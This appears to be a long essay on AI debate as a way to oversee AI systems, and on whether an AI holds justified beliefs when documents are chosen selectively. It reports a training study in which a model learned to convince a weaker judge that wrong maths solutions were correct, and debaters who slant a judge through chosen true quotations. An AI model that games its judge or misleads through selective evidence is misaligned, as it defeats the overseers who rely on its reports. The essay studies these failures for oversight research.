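In debates with verified quotations, the debaters can read a text, but the judge sees only their arguments and the short quotations they choose. Software compares each quotation with the text and marks the ones that match exactly, so the judge knows those are genuine. But the debaters choose quotations in order to win, and the software doesn't check what they leave out.

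Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions, mainly about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The experimenters keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. One question is what shows that a retired space pilot is humble. Two writers each defended one of the answers with a real passage from the story. The writer defending the correct answer, that he didn't expect to be a celebrity at a fashionable bar, quoted his conversation there. The writer defending the wrong answer, about his behaviour at a banquet, quoted a passage in which he would have preferred something more tangible than a gold watch.

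### The first experiments

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for one answer or the other and support it with one to three excerpts from the story. The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds to answer and could consult the whole story. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had both sides' excerpts. Adding the arguments brought no further improvement, and a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

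Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers never responded to each other. But when they added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people still answered questions about as accurately without the arguments as with them.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave the judges no direct access to the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of highlighted, verbatim quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

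Judges chose the right answer in 84% of these debates, having seen 3.5% of the story on average. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or flawed. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 quoted much less than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

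In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one.

| Judge's help | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap between that score and the score of a judge with no information about the story.

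Verification mattered a lot in a separate test with model judges. Accuracy fell when the debaters could only argue, because the one defending the wrong answer could lie more easily, and it was highest when they could only quote. However, model judges sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified.

### What an opponent adds

The comparison with a single adviser is useful because the judge reads about the same amount in both cases. In Khan's experiment, for example, the limit was 900 words total, whether one model wrote them or two. A difference in accuracy therefore can't come from debate giving the judge more text.

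A single clever arguer can leave out whatever hurts his case. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky says that two such arguers, like the prosecution and defence in a court, are "almost as good" as one curious inquirer. Each side has a motive to present the evidence that favours it.

An opponent can also help a judge learn from what is not quoted. Suppose a judge has read a genuine quotation supporting an answer and thinks the answer has a 50% chance of being right. Suppose also that the story contains a passage undermining that quotation in 90% of cases where the answer is wrong and in 10% of cases where it is right. A lone adviser will never show such a passage, so the judge learns nothing from not seeing one.

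If the debate also has an opponent who finds the passage 80% of the time when it exists, he will have nothing to show in 28% of the cases where the answer is wrong and 92% of the cases where it is right. His failure to produce the passage then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 3.3, raising its probability to 77%. If he finds such passages only 20% of the time, his failure to produce one raises the probability to just 54%. So an incompetent opponent is only slightly better than none, which may be part of why GPT-4 did so badly in 2023.

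The mistakes that Michael and colleagues recorded support this explanation. In 52% of the sessions where a single human adviser led the judge to the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser. Judges with a single adviser made more mistakes than judges of debates, even though they saw more genuine text. Advisers quoted more per round than debaters did, and their judges saw 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates.

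Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, that debating strategies which won more often led to more accurate verdicts. The correlation was 0.89 in one test, but that test had only ten questions.

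The single adviser is a weak baseline for debate, though, because the experimenters make it argue for the wrong answer half the time. Real advisers are usually right more often than that. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledged this weakness and also tested advisers that chose their own answer. Judges found these advisers equally convincing whether they had chosen correctly or not. When an opponent argued the other side, judges were slightly less likely to accept a correct choice but much better at rejecting a wrong one. I expect most people would accept that trade-off if they couldn't check the answer themselves.

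It is less clear that the debaters need to answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a comparison with two separate advisers, one for each answer:

| Questions | One adviser | Two separate advisers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement on the easier questions came from hearing the second side, though rebuttal may have helped on the harder ones. This makes the disappointing results from 2022 seem less surprising. The judges who did best in those experiments already had excerpts from both sides, so the experiments mostly tested how much arguments added to those excerpts.

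### Where two selections still mislead

Two opposed debaters can both leave out the same fact. The simplest reason is that neither notices it. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater did not present important evidence when it was needed. Khan's team likewise found that human judges' mistakes were most often caused by a weak case for the right answer, usually with poorly chosen quotations. Using the same model for both debaters removes the unequal skill that critics complain about in courts, but both copies may well overlook the same passage.

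The fact may also help neither side. If one debater blames the butler for a theft and the other blames the cook, neither has a reason to quote the passage that incriminates the gardener. The experiments rule this out by always making one of the two answers correct, but Yudkowsky warns that real problems often have more than two sides. An ordinary judge can't make up for the omission. As *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out, a judge limited to a fixed packet of material can't gather the decisive evidence missing from it.

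A different problem arises when the evidence is spread thinly over a large collection. In a debate about whether a hotel is clean, each debater might quote five of 1,000 guest reviews. The judge would then read five complaints and five compliments whether 100 guests complained or 900 did. An honest debater could report the total, but the quotation software can't confirm it, because no review contains that number. Michael and colleagues list knowledge drawn from many examples as an open problem for debate, whereas their own debaters could settle most questions by revealing a tiny part of one story.

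Quotations can also lose their meaning outside the text. "I never saw her again" looks like a plain statement until the reader learns that the narrator is lying to the police. The opponent can quote his admission if he makes one two pages later, but 250 characters of quotation won't reveal the lie if the only clue is the tone of the whole chapter. A good rebuttal also works only if the judge takes it in, and in 38% of the human debates that judges decided wrongly, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side.

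In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how much presentation can sway a judge who hasn't read the text. Models debated who was guilty in detective stories. The debaters could interpret the facts differently but not invent any, and each opened with true facts that favoured its side. The researchers then rewrote one side's later turns to add jargon, logical fallacies, length, or repeated emphasis on a point introduced early.

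Among 369 participants, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The extra length also added one more supporting reason, so the experiment didn't test style alone. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges, which probably makes the effect larger than it would be for a typical debate.

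Selection can also do harm when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often win with many different sets of true claims, and can choose a set that also gives the judge some other impression. In the theft debate, the winning side might prove that the butler did it while choosing passages that make the cook look like a drunk. The opponent may have little reason to object if the cook's drinking doesn't affect the verdict. In their mathematical model, a slant too small to change who wins can still convey more and more about a side issue with each round.

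### Newer debaters and judges

Nobody seems to have used models released in 2026 to repeat the experiment with verified quotations and human judges. The more recent studies test judges who know less than the debaters in other ways.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave GPT-4o scientific sources to cite on disputed claims about COVID-19. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. When a judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time.

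Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar scientific and technical topics without a hidden text to quote from. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates but didn't improve after single-adviser sessions. The gain is substantial, but 57.6% is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing on two-way questions.

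The results for model judges were mixed. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. This matters for any plan to have one AI system protect another from one-sided evidence, because hearing both sides doesn't reliably help the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason. Its judges could see the whole programming task or logic puzzle, a proposed solution, and a critic's view of that solution. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking once they had a critique, tending to summarise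 it instead. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

Elasky and colleagues also note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. This is disappointing for researchers who want to supervise models that reason better than people do, but it is encouraging for using debate to address selected evidence, because an opponent's role is to retrieve what the other side left out.

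On three tasks with hidden articles and verified passages, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat both a single adviser and a judge with no help, but not a judge who read the article. An AI system that can read the full text should therefore probably do so. Debate makes more sense when the text is too long to read or when the judge is a person with little time.

Developers can also use debate during training, by rewarding a model for convincing a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to convince the judge that wrong solutions were correct. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. But the critic had to keep to a limit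 of at most 150 words. In early trials without a word limit, it learned to win almost every time by writing at length. Such a limit also leaves less room for the context of a quotation.

In all these experiments, parties who want to win choose the evidence. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) keeps the single adviser but lets the judge choose what to check. An adviser might claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser, acting as judge, picks requirements at random and checks them against fixed records. If one of twenty requirements is broken, ten different random checks have a 50% chance of finding it, however cleverly the adviser argues. Zhang and colleagues prove limits on how often such a procedure accepts a false claim, given known error rates for each check. They haven't yet tested it with people, and their simulations with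 pairs of models gave mixed results.

Random sampling would help with the hotel too. A judge who draws 20 reviews at random should see about 2 complaints if 100 of the 1,000 guests complained, and about 18 if 900 did. She would need access to the full set of reviews, and some assurance that the hotel hadn't deleted any before she drew her sample.

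## Whether an AI system can hold a justified belief

In many of the debate experiments, a person gave the verdict, and people hold beliefs. When an AI system draws the conclusion instead, there may be no belief that could be justified.

Suppose a couple want to buy a house and ask an AI assistant whether the cellar floods. The seller uploads six genuine documents, including a survey from a dry August and letters from two neighbours, but leaves out two insurance claims for flood damage. The assistant concludes that the cellar stays dry, budgets nothing for drainage and drafts an offer at full price.

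### Whether language models have beliefs

On one view, the assistant that answered "the cellar stays dry" believes nothing about the cellar. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe a language model's answer as a random walk through a network of word fragments, in which each step depends on probabilities learned from text. They argue that nothing in this process separates true continuations from false ones, and that adding document retrieval makes a model more convincing but not more knowledgeable.

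This may be a fair description of the mechanism, but it doesn't settle whether the system has beliefs. Brains work by cells passing signals to each other, and a person can believe that it is raining even though no single cell does. Many philosophers think belief depends on what the whole system does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of theories imply that language agents, which combine a language model with memory and the ability to act, can have beliefs. One exception is a theory that ties belief to how human minds in particular work.

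The claim that nothing inside a model separates true from false also looks too strong. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, cites an experiment that used a simple classifier to distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones based on the model's internal states. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave a score of only 0.74.

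Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it helps to treat models as having beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient should have a kidney test, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. They asked about each case in 16 ways, including requests for a probability, a decision, or a bet at stated odds. If a model has something like a belief about a case, a single number, its degree of belief, should account for all 16 answers.

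They estimated that number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions depended more on the wording. For instance, these models often needed more confidence to act when the choice was framed as a bet.

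These results support talking about belief in the modest sense of a state that guides assertion, inference and action, although, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic can accept all of them and still deny that models have beliefs. Agolli adds that a believer relies on a claim without conditions, whereas someone with a working hypothesis explores its consequences only to decide what to check. By that test, the house assistant was well past a working hypothesis when it drafted a full-price offer. Even if we don't call its state a belief, we can ask whether that state had good support.

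### Whether the justification belongs to the user

A third view is that people hold the justification, even when they get the information from a machine. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes reliably passing on information from understanding why it is true. Language models can reliably pass on information, but they depend on people who already understood why it was true. Hila worries that users who settle for reliable answers will stop trying to understand them.

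*Beyond transparency* (2025) sets a less demanding standard, called computational reliabilism. Under this standard, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. She doesn't need to see inside it, but its developers must have built and maintained it using suitable methods, tests and expertise. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) examines how far the support for relying on an individual recommendation extends, for example whether it holds throughout the situation at hand or only in some more specific versions of it. The extent of this support need not match the recommendation's correctness or the model's confidence.

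This view is practical because nobody has to settle whether software has beliefs, and the couple are the ones who will pay for the drainage. But asking whether the couple's belief is justified, rather than the assistant's, doesn't solve the problem of the missing claims. Their belief rests on the same six documents, and if the assistant's summary doesn't mention that the seller chose the documents, the couple may be in a worse position to judge than the assistant was.

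### Evidentialism and the requirement of total evidence

Feldman and Conee (1985) gave the name "evidentialism" to the view that justification depends on the quality of the believer's evidence. If the assistant received the six documents with no sign of who had chosen them, an evidentialist can say its belief was justified but wrong, like the belief in the drug with ten missing studies.

An assistant that reasons well from genuine documents seems to have done everything that evidentialism requires. This is the strongest objection to the claim that data integrity does not guarantee justified belief.

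The best reply is that the assistant's evidence includes how the documents reached it. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin credit the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the statistician I. J. Good with defending the principle of total evidence, which requires people to use all the available evidence when they estimate a probability. If the assistant knows that the seller uploaded the files, its evidence is that someone who wants to sell the house chose to send a survey that found no damp. This is weaker evidence than a clean survey from a surveyor the couple picked, for the same reason that three Heads are weaker evidence when the reporter went looking for them.

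Peter Fisher Epstein devised examples in which he thinks the principle leads to mistaken conclusions. Barrett and Sober (2020), in *The Requirement of Total Evidence*, argue that his analysis of the most interesting example is flawed.

The reply works only if the assistant has some information about how the files arrived. Even without a label, it might know that sellers tend to send flattering documents, or at least recognise that it doesn't know who chose these. Either would be a reason for less confidence. If it had no such information, an evidentialist should probably accept that the belief was justified. Data integrity still wouldn't guarantee justified belief, because an assistant that knows the seller chose the files and ignores this has an unjustified belief even though all its data is genuine.

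It is also hard to say what evidence a language model has. It can draw on the text in front of it and on a great deal of information absorbed in training, some of which it uses only when it reasons at length. In the test on conflicting facts, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported both accounts more often when it reasoned first. If information from training counts as evidence even when the model doesn't recall it, the house assistant's belief may be unjustified because of something about sellers that it absorbed in training but never used. Philosophers have a similar problem with people who have forgotten their evidence.

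### Reliabilism: which process and which environment?

Reliabilism, the main rival theory, bases justification on the reliability of the process that produced a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* quotes Alvin Goldman's influential 1979 version, which requires that the process be reliable in the kind of environment where the belief was formed, and that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led it not to hold the belief. If the house assistant could have searched the council's flood records, and doing so would have led it to drop its belief, the belief fails the second condition.

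Whether the first condition is met depends on how we describe the process. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time when a neutral party supplies the documents and 60% of the time when a seller does, and that sellers supply them in one case out of ten. The process is right 91.5% of the time if we describe it as "answering questions from documents", but only 60% of the time if we describe it as "answering questions from documents that a seller chose". If we narrowed the description until it covered only this cellar, the process would be right either always or never. Philosophers call this the generality problem and have not agreed on a solution.

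*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) judges an AI system's reliability across the kinds of cases in which people use it for a given purpose. This helps, but somebody still has to choose the kinds. It seems sensible to separate cases by who supplied the documents, because the error rate depends heavily on the supplier and users can often find out who it was. Test results from a different environment can be very misleading. The pneumonia model was accurate on patients who had received the usual care, but that accuracy gave no assurance about asthma patients sent home on the model's advice.

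Under any account of justification that includes the supplier, data integrity clearly doesn't guarantee it, because a seller can make the assistant's method unreliable without altering any documents.

### The new evil demon problem

The best-known objection to reliabilism compares a deceived person with her undeceived twin. In Graham's version, from *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Norma is walking in a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but a computer feeds them to her as she floats in a vat. Her beliefs about her surroundings are nearly all false, and her perception is completely unreliable. Yet most philosophers who have discussed such cases feel that she is as justified as Norma, because she responds to her experiences in the same sensible way. If they are right, justification doesn't require reliability.

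The twins example is more realistic with AI systems. Suppose a second seller, whose cellar really is dry, uploads six documents with the same wording to another copy of the assistant. The two copies could still reason differently, because models reason partly at random. When Smolin and Wilder had two models work through the same cases several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities the models gave for a case came from which line of reasoning they had followed. But if both copies happen to reason identically, the only difference between them is whether the seller had something to hide.

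For an evidentialist, the two copies are equally justified. For a simple reliabilist, the answer depends on what counts as the environment. If it includes only the seller each copy is dealing with, the copy with the honest seller may be justified and the other not. If it includes house sellers in general, the copies are equally reliable, so they are either both justified or both unjustified.

Some reliabilists answer the objection by accepting that Vicki is unjustified and saying that she is merely rational. Others say that her way of forming beliefs has to be reliable only in a special set of circumstances. In 1986 Goldman proposed "normal worlds", which fit our general beliefs about the actual world, but he gave up the idea two years later. One reason was an imagined species with accurate clairvoyance, whose beliefs seem justified even though clairvoyance wouldn't work in a normal world.

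Goldman had also suggested counting only environments that nobody has manipulated. In the case of selected evidence, this would exclude the environment the seller manipulated, but it would make the deceived assistant's belief justified, because the assistant's method works well when nobody interferes. Graham also objects that people manipulate their environments all the time, for instance by turning on the lights. The same is true of AI systems' environments, since someone designs almost every prompt, document collection and search program they use.

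One could also deny that the twins have the same evidence. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* argues that evidence typically includes publicly known facts about the world, which a victim of radical deception would lack, though such a victim can often still have justified beliefs. This response helps less when the deception uses selected truths, because the deceived assistant's survey, unlike the park that Vicki seems to see, is real, and it accurately reports a dry cellar in August. The assistant's evidence differs from its twin's only if evidence includes facts about the selection that neither twin knows.

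### Blameless beliefs and lucky ones

Someone who thinks the deceived assistant's belief is unjustified can still say that the assistant did nothing wrong. People often excuse a harmful act by someone who couldn't have known the relevant facts, without calling the act right. In 1988 Goldman drew a similar distinction between strong justification, which requires a reliable process, and weak justification, which a blameless believer can have even if the process is unreliable.

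Critics replied that Vicki seems just as justified as Norma, so a lesser kind of justification doesn't capture the intuition. Blamelessness also seems too easy to achieve. A brainwashed person may be blameless, but Vicki's beliefs appear to have more in their favour than his.

Blame may not apply to software, but the distinction still helps developers fix the assistant. If the assistant knew that the seller had chosen the files and ignored this, they should improve its reasoning. If it had no way of knowing, they should change what it receives, perhaps by labelling each document with its supplier's name.

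A belief based on selected evidence can also be true by luck. Suppose the council has just finished a storm drain that will keep the cellar dry for good, and neither the seller nor the assistant knows about it. The assistant's belief is now true, but none of its six documents concerns the drain. If the council had run out of money before finishing the drain, the seller would have sent the same documents and the assistant would have reached the same conclusion, which would have been false.

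Philosophers call examples like this Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published two in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemology*, most philosophers take his examples as proof that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. The assistant's answer here would pass a test that checks only whether answers are correct.

### How models respond to different kinds of evidence

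Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether models adjust their confidence as Bayesian theory requires. Evidence for an answer should raise confidence in it, evidence against should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now well out of date, and asked them questions with different kinds of accompanying text. These are GPT-3.5's results on science questions:

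| Text supplied with the question | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% |
| True evidence | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| About half of the true sentences | 92.8% | 77.0% |
| True evidence plus some conflicting sentences | 94.5% | 84.7% |
| Conflicting sentences only | 82.7% | 57.2% |
| Evidence for a different question | 71.4% | 53.0% |
| A guess or poor reasoning that reaches the right answer | 83.5% | 85.4% |

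True evidence had the right effect. Conflicting evidence lowered accuracy a lot but confidence only slightly, and only GPT-4o became significantly less confident across the tests. Irrelevant evidence should have made no difference, but it reduced both confidence and accuracy. Some loss of confidence might be reasonable, because a reader who expects a helpful passage and gets a useless one may suspect something is wrong.

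The guesses parallel the storm drain case, but with measured results. The model was right more often with the guesses than with good evidence, so a reader could not tell from its accuracy that the support was poor.

Removing half of the true sentences is the closest the study comes to testing selected evidence. Accuracy fell by 7.1 percentage points but confidence by only 1.5, so the model's confidence barely reflected the missing sentences. However, Kim and colleagues didn't remove sentences in order to favour a wrong answer. A proper test of selection would keep only the true sentences that support a wrong answer.

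Kim and colleagues suggest that these models lack justified belief in the Bayesian sense, but warn that their results are not conclusive. Their study had no human comparison group, and people break Bayesian rules too. The models that Smolin and Wilder tested in 2026 were more consistent from one question to the next, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still respond badly to new evidence.

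### Evidence about one's own reliability

A warning that someone selected the documents is higher-order evidence, or evidence about the quality of one's evidence or reasoning. Agolli asks how an AI agent should respond to such evidence. In the main example, an agent correctly concludes that a program has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns, without finding any error, that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent accepts the warning but still believes its conclusion.

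Some philosophers think that the agent in such a case should give up the conclusion, others that it should reject the misleading warning, and others that it can reasonably keep both. A designer might prefer a simple veto, under which the agent drops any conclusion that fails its self-assessment. Agolli uses invented numbers to show how a veto can backfire.

Suppose an agent gets warnings that 1,000 of its conclusions are unsound, and 900 of the warnings are right. It earns a point for keeping a soundly reasoned conclusion and loses one for keeping an unsound one. Dropping every conclusion scores 0, and keeping them all scores −800. Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. Keeping only the conclusions with the signal scores 50.

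The agent's self-assessment can't detect this signal, but it uses other information and is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. Even so, giving it a veto lowers the score from 50 to 37. The veto affects only the 101 conclusions that the agent would otherwise keep and the self-assessment rejects, and 57 of those are sound. Agolli therefore recommends that an unfavourable self-assessment should lead the agent to check a conclusion, and should force the agent to drop it only if there is evidence that such vetoes help.

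It isn't known whether any current agent has such a signal. Agolli cites a study in which models readily changed their answers in response to contrary advice when their confidence was below a certain level, and abruptly became resistant above it. In another study, the most capable models detected a concept that a researcher had planted in their internal states only about 20% of the time, even under the best conditions. But nobody has measured whether a model's internal states track the soundness of its reasoning rather than the correctness of its answers.

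Even a perfect signal of this kind wouldn't have helped the house assistant. Agolli counts reasoning as sound if it responds competently to the available information, even when that information is misleading. The assistant's reasoning from its six documents could be sound by this standard, and rechecking every step would then only confirm the conclusion. The assistant needed a warning about the documents, and could then have sensibly asked the seller for the insurance history.

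### Why selected truths may give no warning

Conflict between documents can provide such a warning. Trpin and Justin give the example of physicists who in 2011 appeared to have measured particles travelling faster than light. The result contradicted established theory so strongly that most of their colleagues suspected a mistake, and the cause turned out to be a badly connected cable. But suspicion of conflicting results can also preserve errors. After Robert Millikan published a slightly wrong value for the electron's charge in 1913, physicists spent decades playing down better measurements that disagreed with it.

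Trpin and Justin studied this with simulated agents that learned how clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass are related. Some agents learned from every batch of observations. Others rejected any batch that would make their picture of the world less coherent. One of the measures of coherence was:

coherence = P(all the statements are true) / P(at least one of them is true)

When 30% of the observed values were wrong at random and the agents started with fairly accurate beliefs, those that rejected incoherent batches ended up much closer to the truth. When errors were rare, rejecting batches did little good and often slowed learning.

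Trpin and Justin then made some observations consistently misleading in one direction, as if a sprinkler company were playing down the effect of rain. With these observations, rejecting incoherent batches never helped and usually did slight harm. One agent that rejected them even moved away from the truth, while an agent that accepted everything moved towards it. They mention publication bias as a real source of consistently misleading evidence. Because the misleading observations in the simulation came from a false model of the world, the results are only indirect evidence of what happens when every item is true.

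Well-chosen truths may cause no alarm because they can score high on coherence under this formula. Suppose that, before reading anything, the assistant gives a 60% chance that the survey is clean and the neighbours report no flooding, and an 80% chance that at least one of these is true. The coherence of the two statements is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Now add the statement that an insurer has paid for flood damage. If the chance that all three are true is 1%, and the chance that at least one is true is 90%, coherence falls to about 0.01.

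The seller left out the claims, so the documents lacked the conflict that might have made the assistant suspicious. If the couple later found and uploaded the claims, an assistant that rejected whatever lowered coherence would discard them and keep the seller's documents.

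## When relying on a source is justified

The house assistant based its beliefs about the cellar on what a surveyor, two neighbours and a few other people had written. Philosophers who study testimony ask when a hearer may accept such statements. Their theories can help with AI systems, but only some of a system's inputs are testimony.

### Which inputs are testimony

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses a thermometer to explain the philosopher Miranda Fricker's distinction between a mere source and an informant. A thermometer gives information without telling anyone anything, and people check whether it is calibrated. With an informant, they also care about honesty, and they can challenge what she says and let her take it back.

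A retrieved article is testimony, because its author makes claims that the system may accept on the author's word. A user's message often mixes testimony with requests, as in "I'm not allergic to penicillin, so what can I take?" A sensor log is a mere source, though a landlord can still mislead with one by exporting only the summer readings from a sensor that measures damp. Another model's answer is harder to classify. The system can challenge the answer as it would an informant's, but there may be nobody who vouches for it.

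Most philosophical work on AI and testimony treats the AI as the speaker. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, ask when people should trust what AI agents tell them. Freiman (2023) argues that someone who believes a chatbot is neither relying on testimony nor reading an instrument. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's assertions can justify a belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them.

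When the AI is the hearer, the speaker is often a person who can be sincere and take responsibility, so doubts about those abilities matter less than how much the system can find out about the speaker. It may receive a passage with no author or date, and most of what it knows about which sources are reliable also came from text that people wrote. Its mistakes are easy to repeat, since a seller who finds six documents that fool one copy of an assistant can try them on every other copy.

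*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) argues that making an AI system ignore who is speaking and judge only what they say is not a neutral policy. It suits a mathematical proof, which the reader can check, but most of what AI systems encounter is testimony they can't check directly. For example, if a conservative institute argues for a carbon tax, its departure from its expected position may be extra evidence that the argument is good, which the same text from an environmental group would lack.

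Current models rate arguments differently depending on the source, though not in a very principled way. In a study that Loi summarises, GPT-6 Sol rated an argument about national security at 0.36 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to CODEPINK, an antiwar group, and at 0.64 when the prompt named College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored 0.74 and 0.72 respectively with the same attributions. A general preference for one group can't explain that pattern. Loi thinks the models sometimes score an argument lower because the group seems unlikely to have made it, although the study didn't isolate that cause.

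### Reductionism, non-reductionism and hybrid views

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. David Hume took this view in the eighteenth century. He thought people's trust in testimony comes only from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony", that is, from having seen that reports usually match the facts. More recent defenders of reductionism include Elizabeth Fricker and Tim Kenyon.

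The best argument for reductionism, which requires positive reasons to trust a source, is that believing a source without them seems gullible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists worry that without this requirement, a reader could justifiably believe a random blogger merely because she had no reason to doubt him.

The main objection to reductionism is that hardly anyone has the reasons reductionists demand. A hearer may have to ask Bill whether Alice tells the truth, and then ask Carly about Bill. Some reductionists answer that the hearer only needs reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, which she might get from years of knowing him. But a three-year-old has no record of her parents' accuracy, and a tourist has none for the stranger who directs him to his hotel. Kenyon replies that the tourist can still draw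 on the context.

A language model is in some ways worse off than the tourist, because if it learned from text that surveyors are usually reliable, that belief also rests on testimony. Training on problems with checkable answers, or running code and seeing the result, may give the model some independent evidence, but very little of it is about surveyors.

Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has reason to doubt it or its source. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, pointed out that trust is strongest in childhood and that experience later restrains it. If trust came from experience, it should start weak and grow, so Reid concluded that people trust others by nature, much as they trust their eyes. Tyler Burge and C. A. J. Coady have defended later versions of non-reductionism.

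This view explains how children and tourists learn from others, but critics say it permits gullibility. In Jennifer Lackey's example, someone finds a diary that an alien has dropped. It appears to be written in English and to describe events on the alien's home planet. The reader has no reason to doubt the diary, but also no reason to think that aliens are honest or that the marks mean what they would in English. Lackey thinks believing the diary would be irrational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* reports a reply by Christopher Green, who imagines someone suddenly transported to a strange room with what looks like a window. If she may believe that the objects outside are real without first ruling out a television screen, it isn't clear why the diary's reader needs more reason to believe what it says.

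Elizabeth Fricker argues that hearers must at least monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson answer that non-reductionists can require this too. Psychologists call this ability epistemic vigilance, which *Under the Influence* (2026) describes as the capacity to monitor other people's reliability and motives. For example, people find research less credible after learning that a private company funded it.

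The presumption of trust seems less safe for an AI system than for a child. Reid's version assumes people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and hearers have some sense of when to doubt them. A child mostly hears from people who care about her, while a web-searching assistant reads pages that anyone can publish, including people who want to manipulate it.

Lackey's hybrid view requires the speaker to actually be reliable and the hearer to have some positive reasons, but only enough that trust isn't irrational. Fricker once proposed another hybrid, in which adults need positive reasons but young children don't. Critics say at least some of these compromises face the old objections or create new ones. Lackey, for instance, still has to say how weak the hearer's reasons can be.

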